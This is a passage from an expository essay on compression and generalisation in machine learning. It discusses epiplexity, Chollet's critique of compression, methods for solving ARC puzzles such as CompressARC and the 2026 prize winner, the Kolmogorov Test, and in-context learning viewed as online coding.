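where $X$ is the data. The epiplexity of the data is $|P^*|$, the length of the program alone. The other term is the part that still looks random to an observer with that much computing time.

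For a fixed dataset, the best description is the one with the shortest total length. When choosing between datasets, the advice is to prefer the one whose best description contains a long program, because a model trained on it has to learn more that other tasks might reuse. By this measure, the labels of Shah and colleagues' stacked images are poor training material, because a model can predict them by telling 0 from 1 without learning anything about cars and trucks.

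A network with a higher log loss can transfer better to a new task. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* trained networks on records of the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position first. Working out the final position from the moves is routine, but inferring the moves from the position is hard. The position-first format gave a higher log loss, and therefore a longer code, as well as a higher epiplexity. After further training, the two kinds of network solved chess puzzles equally well, but the position-first networks were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

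Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the link between epiplexity and transfer "largely untested", although the two papers share some authors. They trained a small language model on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia, computer code and medical papers, and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and the average score on seven standard tests. The evidence is borderline (p = 0.05) because the correlation is based on only five kinds of text. They also used an estimate of epiplexity to decide which kinds of text a model should see next. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the average score from 42.2% without selection to 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier method. For models a tenth that size, the lead over the earlier method was 0.1 percentage points,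 well within the variation between runs.

In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) built two artificial collections of sequences to break the link between learned structure and accuracy on changed data. Each sequence has a long background and a short ending that can carry the signal for a later task. The signal is present in only about 10% of the sequences in Collection A, which has a rich, regular background, and in about 95% of those in Collection B, which has a simpler one. Li trained a network on each collection, froze it, trained a small classifier on its internal state and tested the classifier on sequences with altered backgrounds. A score meant to measure learned structure ranked A higher in all three runs, but B gave better accuracy in two of them.

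Li's score is essentially the best log loss a network reached on held-out data, with the sign reversed. Epiplexity differs from log loss, and in the chess experiment it was higher for the format with the worse log loss. Li's result therefore counts more directly against using low log loss to predict transfer than against using epiplexity. Epiplexity could still fail in the same way, since a long program can mostly model the background.

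## Compressing the test problem itself: ARC puzzles and short programs

A shortcut causes errors when a model learns it from old data and applies it to new data. One way to limit these errors is to wait for the new problem and then look for a short description of that problem alone. Researchers have tried this mainly on ARC, a collection of visual puzzles. The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC in a 2019 paper that also disputes the idea that intelligence is compression.

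### Chollet's objection

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill at one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore compares the skill a system gains on unfamiliar tasks with the knowledge it started with and the practice it had.

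Preparing for an uncertain future is, in Chollet's words, "antagonistic to policy compression", where a policy is a program that chooses actions. The shortest program that would have behaved ideally for the first ten years of a child's life leaves out everything that was not useful in those years, so it would perform badly in the decades that follow. Chollet has since made the same point about investing. The best rule for the past twenty years of share prices is to buy the few shares that rose most, but an investor who doesn't know the future spreads the money across many.

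The same paper uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure how far a task goes beyond its training data. Let TrainSol be the shortest program that does best in training, and Sol the shortest program that does well enough at test. The generalisation difficulty is

$$\frac{K(\text{Sol}\mid\text{TrainSol})}{K(\text{Sol})},$$

the share of the test solution that the training solution doesn't supply. For the coloured objects, knowing the colour rule hardly helps anyone write down the shape rule, so the ratio is close to 1. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) objects that the value depends on the choice of universal machine, and regards the theory as a source of inspiration for Chollet's approach more than as its foundation.

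Chollet also gives an example with labelled points on a line, where the shortest rule that fits the training points fails at test, but copying the label of the nearest known point works. In a version with invented numbers, −0.8 is labelled "no", and 0.1 and 0.9 are labelled "yes". The very short rule "Is the number positive?" fits all three. It labels −0.2 "no", while the nearest-point rule labels it "yes" because the nearest known point is 0.1. If "yes" is correct, the nearest-point rule is right, even though its program is longer because it has to store all three points. The short rule would be right if the true boundary were at zero, so the example gives no general reason to prefer longer programs.

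Defenders of compression have a good reply to the example of the child. Hutter's ideal agent compresses its observations, whereas Chollet's argument is about compressing behaviour. A lossless description of ten years of experience can't omit the parts that were useless at the time. Solomonoff induction also keeps longer programs that differ from the shortest only in what they predict next, which is roughly the kind of hedging Chollet recommends. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015) adds that Hutter's agent is provably general, unlike a chess program that replaces human reasoning with deep search. It concludes that general data compression is the right route to general intelligence.

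These replies apply to an ideal that no computer can run. Chollet's description exactly fits a trained model that has kept one short rule and stopped learning, such as the frozen colour model.

### How an ARC puzzle works

An ARC puzzle usually shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every object shifts one cell to the right except for its bottom and right edges. In another, a green line has to reach a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall. The usual scoring allows two guesses, and a guess counts only if the grid's size and every cell are right.

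No two puzzles share a rule, so memorising old rules doesn't help much. The rules draw on ideas that nearly all people have, such as counting, movement and the persistence of objects. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the original version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, usually combine several rules, and at least two untrained members of the public solved each one.

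A puzzle also has a description length. *MADIL* (2025), a program that applies the MDL principle to ARC, starts from a code that uses $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits for each cell, because there are ten colours. A ten-by-ten grid then takes 332 bits, plus a few for its size.

*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) reports that, for one puzzle, stating the rule lengthened the model from 18 to 127 bits and shortened the code for the grids from 12,359 to 1,711. The output grids took no bits because the rule and the input grids determined them. The calculation counts each example ten times, which makes it easier for a rule to save more bits than it adds. If each example were counted once, the total would still have fallen from about 1,254 bits to 299.

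### One network for each puzzle

CompressARC, from Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), tries to solve these puzzles purely by compression. Inspired by the Hutter Prize, Liao and Gu aim for the shortest program that prints every puzzle in the collection, with the missing grids filled in any way. If the rule behind a puzzle allows a shorter description of its grids, the program should be shortest when it fills in the missing grid by the same rule.

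Nobody can search through all programs, so Liao and Gu consider only programs of one form, which for each puzzle do the following:

1. Draw a set of random numbers from bell curves of width 1 centred on zero.
2. Use a small neural network to turn these numbers into colour probabilities for every cell of every grid, including the missing one.
3. Draw the colours from those probabilities.

A computer's random numbers follow from a seed, so the program can print a particular puzzle if it contains suitable seeds. The first seed has to produce useful inputs for the network. Drawing them from adjusted bell curves, with centres $\mu$ and widths $\sigma$, takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the adjusted curves and the standard ones. The second seed has to produce the known grids exactly, which takes about as many bits as the network's log loss on them. The missing grid adds nothing,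 since any colours are acceptable there. CompressARC therefore minimises

$$D\big(N(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,N(0,1)\big)+\text{log loss on the known grids},$$

with the first term added up over all the inputs.

An input that keeps its standard bell curve takes no bits to encode. If training moves the curve's centre to 2 and narrows its width to 0.1, the input takes about 5.5 bits. Giving the network information about the puzzle therefore adds bits to the description.

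Finding the seeds themselves would take far too much time, so Liao and Gu calculate only the seeds' lengths. For each puzzle, they start with random weights, adjust the weights and the bell curves for 2,000 steps (about 20 minutes), and read the answer from the network's output for the missing grid.

The formula leaves out the network's 76,000 weights, whose length Liao and Gu treat as constant. At 16 bits each, the weights would take 1.2 million bits per puzzle, while eight uncompressed grids of 20 by 20 cells take only about 10,600, so a real archive made this way would be much larger than the puzzles. It is mostly the network's design that prevents the whole puzzle from being stored in the uncounted weights. By default the network treats all colours, rotations, reflections and orders of the examples alike, so most of what is particular to one colour or direction has to come through the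 inputs, where the formula counts it. Liao and Gu also give the log loss extra weight because that worked better. The method therefore penalises information about the puzzle, an approach inspired by description length, rather than literally searching for the shortest program.

#### Colouring the boxes

One puzzle shows how a solution develops. Light blue lines divide each grid into boxes, and the task is to colour the boxes by position: black in the corners, magenta in the middle, red at the top, blue at the bottom, green on the right and yellow on the left.

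After 50 steps, the network had copied the light blue lines into the missing grid but gave most other cells a similar colour. After 150 steps, neighbouring cells had similar colours, and after 200 the lines separated larger patches. By step 350, the boxes at the sides had the right colours, and only the middle was still uncertain. At the end, 14 of the 18 groups of inputs contained no information. The other four included the positions of the dividing rows and columns and a table that matched colours to directions, which is close to how a person would write the rule down.

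The pressure to save bits can also remove necessary information. In some repeated runs, one of the four necessary groups lost its information during training, and CompressARC then usually failed to find the right answer.

### Scores and failures

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 34.75% of the puzzles in the official training set. It hadn't trained on either set. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs an annual contest on the puzzles, reports a score of about 4% on ARC-AGI-2 and gave the paper third place among its 2025 paper awards.

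A standard image network trained only on the solved pairs of each puzzle got 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles right. CompressARC's 20% is impressive by comparison, but the two systems differ in design as well as in objective, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of compression. Liao and Gu call their architecture heavily engineered. It has operations for moving things by one cell and for carrying a value along a row, for example. CompressARC never trains on other puzzles, but Liao and Gu used the official training puzzles to decide what to build into it.

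CompressARC's failures follow from the same design. It works out as much of a puzzle as its operations allow and guesses the rest. In one puzzle, a pattern must continue from the edge of the grid to the centre. CompressARC continued it correctly for a short distance and then guessed, because its operations extend patterns well only over short ranges. A rule that is short in English can be long or impossible to express in the form of program that CompressARC considers.

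Other systems use compression with different built-in knowledge. Case and Danger describe AlexNot in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot has no neural network. It uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide a search for readable programs that best compress the puzzle, and takes about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small Transformer called mdlARC from scratch on both the official training puzzles and the evaluation puzzles, with the evaluation answers hidden. Unlike CompressARC, mdlARC can apply what it learns from one puzzle to another.

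### The 2026 grand prize

On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed the 85% mark for the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize, which nobody had reached before. Yi-Chia Chen, working with Simon Frieder's Fields Model Initiative, won with 91.25% on the private puzzles, according to their press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (APA-OTS, 2026). The competition had 3,543 teams. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the previous year's winning score as 24.03% and mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69%.

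| System | Main source of knowledge before the puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | hand-built network | about 4% |
| mdlARC | other ARC puzzles | 7% |
| AlexNot | hand-written pattern detectors | 13.33% |
| NVARC, 2025 winner | large set of synthetic puzzles | 24.03% |
| AlexNot and NVARC combined | both of the above | 31.53% |
| Fields Model, 2026 winner | pretrained language model | 91.25% |

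The scores come from different sets of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so small gaps mean little, but the winner's lead is far too large for the difference in puzzles to explain.

The winning method doesn't appear to minimise description length. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Several agents independently write and test programs that transform the grids, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The abstract doesn't mention a preference for short programs. It mentions compression only of the language model, whose weights the team pruned and rounded to fit the system on the contest's hardware. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

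The method is still related to compression. If a language model writes a program with probability $2^{-L}$, then $L$ is the program's length in bits when encoded using the model. Sampling many programs and keeping those that reproduce the solved pairs therefore favours programs with short encodings, where "short" means probable given what the model learned in training. This resembles Solomonoff induction with a learned preference in place of raw program length. On this reading, the winning team gained most from a better idea of which rules are likely, which came from pretraining that CompressARC does not use.

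A system's score also depends on what it retains about the new problem. In ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, the puzzles are small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when it could carry its reasoning over from move to move, and 70.3% in the standard setup.

### Asking for the shortest program

ARC scores the answer, regardless of the length of the rule that produced it. In *The Kolmogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) score the program itself. They give a language model a sequence of numbers and ask for the shortest Python program that prints it. Running the program shows whether it is correct, so a model can't get credit for a description that only looks plausible.

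They used 128-byte pieces of speech, human DNA and enwik9, along with artificial sequences made by random short programs. They also trained their own models, SeqCoder, on a million artificial sequences paired with the programs that made them. The third column shows the gzipped length of GPT-4o's correct programs divided by the gzipped length of the original sequence. A figure above 1 means gzip alone would have done better.

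| Data | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, length relative to gzip | SeqCoder-8B, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 8-bit | 36.4% | 1.43 | 0.1% |
| DNA | 50.3% | 1.73 | 0% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.2% | 1.94 | 0% |
| Artificial sequences | 44.7% | 1.65 | 92.5% |

A program can produce a sequence correctly without compressing it, by containing the whole sequence. Some of the models' programs did this in needlessly complicated ways. For 128 bytes of Wikipedia, containing the text may be the best option. A strong language model can encode such a passage in few bits, but a stand-alone program would have to include the necessary knowledge of English, which takes far more than 128 bytes. The long programs for text are therefore weak evidence of poor reasoning. The failures on artificial sequences are stronger evidence, because short programs for those certainly exist.

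SeqCoder's correct programs for artificial sequences were 0.56 times as long as gzip's output, but it almost never wrote a correct program for real data. It had learned to find short programs for sequences from one source, and that skill didn't carry over to others. Compressing a new sequence at test time doesn't avoid distribution shift if the system learned how to compress from a different kind of data.

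GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Yoran and colleagues found similar results for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from the same year. Current coding agents can run their programs, see the errors and revise, as the winning ARC entry did, so these scores don't predict how well such agents would perform.

### Learning within the context

A language model can also fit a new problem without writing a program or changing its weights. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) shows that this in-context learning is a form of online coding. The online code length of a sequence equals the total log loss that developers minimise when they train a model to predict the next item. The network's weights act as the learning rule, and its internal activity after reading the examples acts as the predictor. Training on many sequences is therefore a search for a learning rule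 that gives short online codes. A rule that only memorises the first few examples predicts the next one badly, which lengthens the code, so training favours rules that find simple patterns quickly.

One of their test tasks is based on the game Mastermind. Each sequence has a secret code of eight digits from 1 to 6, and the model sees random guesses together with the number of correct digits in each. There are $6^8$ possible codes, about 1.7 million, so naming one takes 20.7 bits. A predictor can start with all codes equally likely and drop those that contradict the answers. By the mixture bound, its total log loss on the answers is then at most 20.7 bits, however many guesses follow. A network trained on enough such games moves towards this ideal without being programmed to keep a list of codes.

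Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the objective is the same, but they don't prove that a trained network reaches the optimum. They found that current in-context learners can underfit, missing patterns in the examples, and can fail on new kinds of task. They also state that the learned rule compresses a new dataset well only if it generalises to that dataset. The language model whose code length doubled on English text with each letter replaced by another did not meet this condition.

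In-context learning therefore still requires a common source, but for tasks rather than for the rules themselves. The new data can follow a rule that never appeared in training, but training must have prepared the model for the kind of task that finding the rule involves.

### Examples that share a rule with the question

Compression at test time does fix one fault of the frozen colour model, which keeps making confident predictions from colour after the reversal. A system that compresses only the new problem has no old labels to outweigh. If the problem includes a few solved examples in which colour predicts the opposite label from before, the shortest description of those examples already includes the reversal.

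The repair depends on having solved examples that come from the new source, as the theory of changing data requires, and that follow the same rule as the question. Suppose the examples in a puzzle keep every red circle and remove every blue square, and the test input is a red square. "Keep what is red" and "keep what is round" fit the examples equally well, so the system prefers whichever rule is shorter in its own language. If the colour rule is three bits shorter, a mixture favours it by eight to one. Only another example, such as one with a blue circle, can show whether the preferred rule is correct.

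ARC's designers mostly prevent such cases by choosing examples from which a person can infer the rule, and tests on volunteers confirmed this for ARC-AGI-2. A doctor who has seen three patients with a new disease has no such assurance that the fourth will follow the same pattern. An opponent who supplies the examples can deliberately pick ones for which the shortest rule that fits is wrong.
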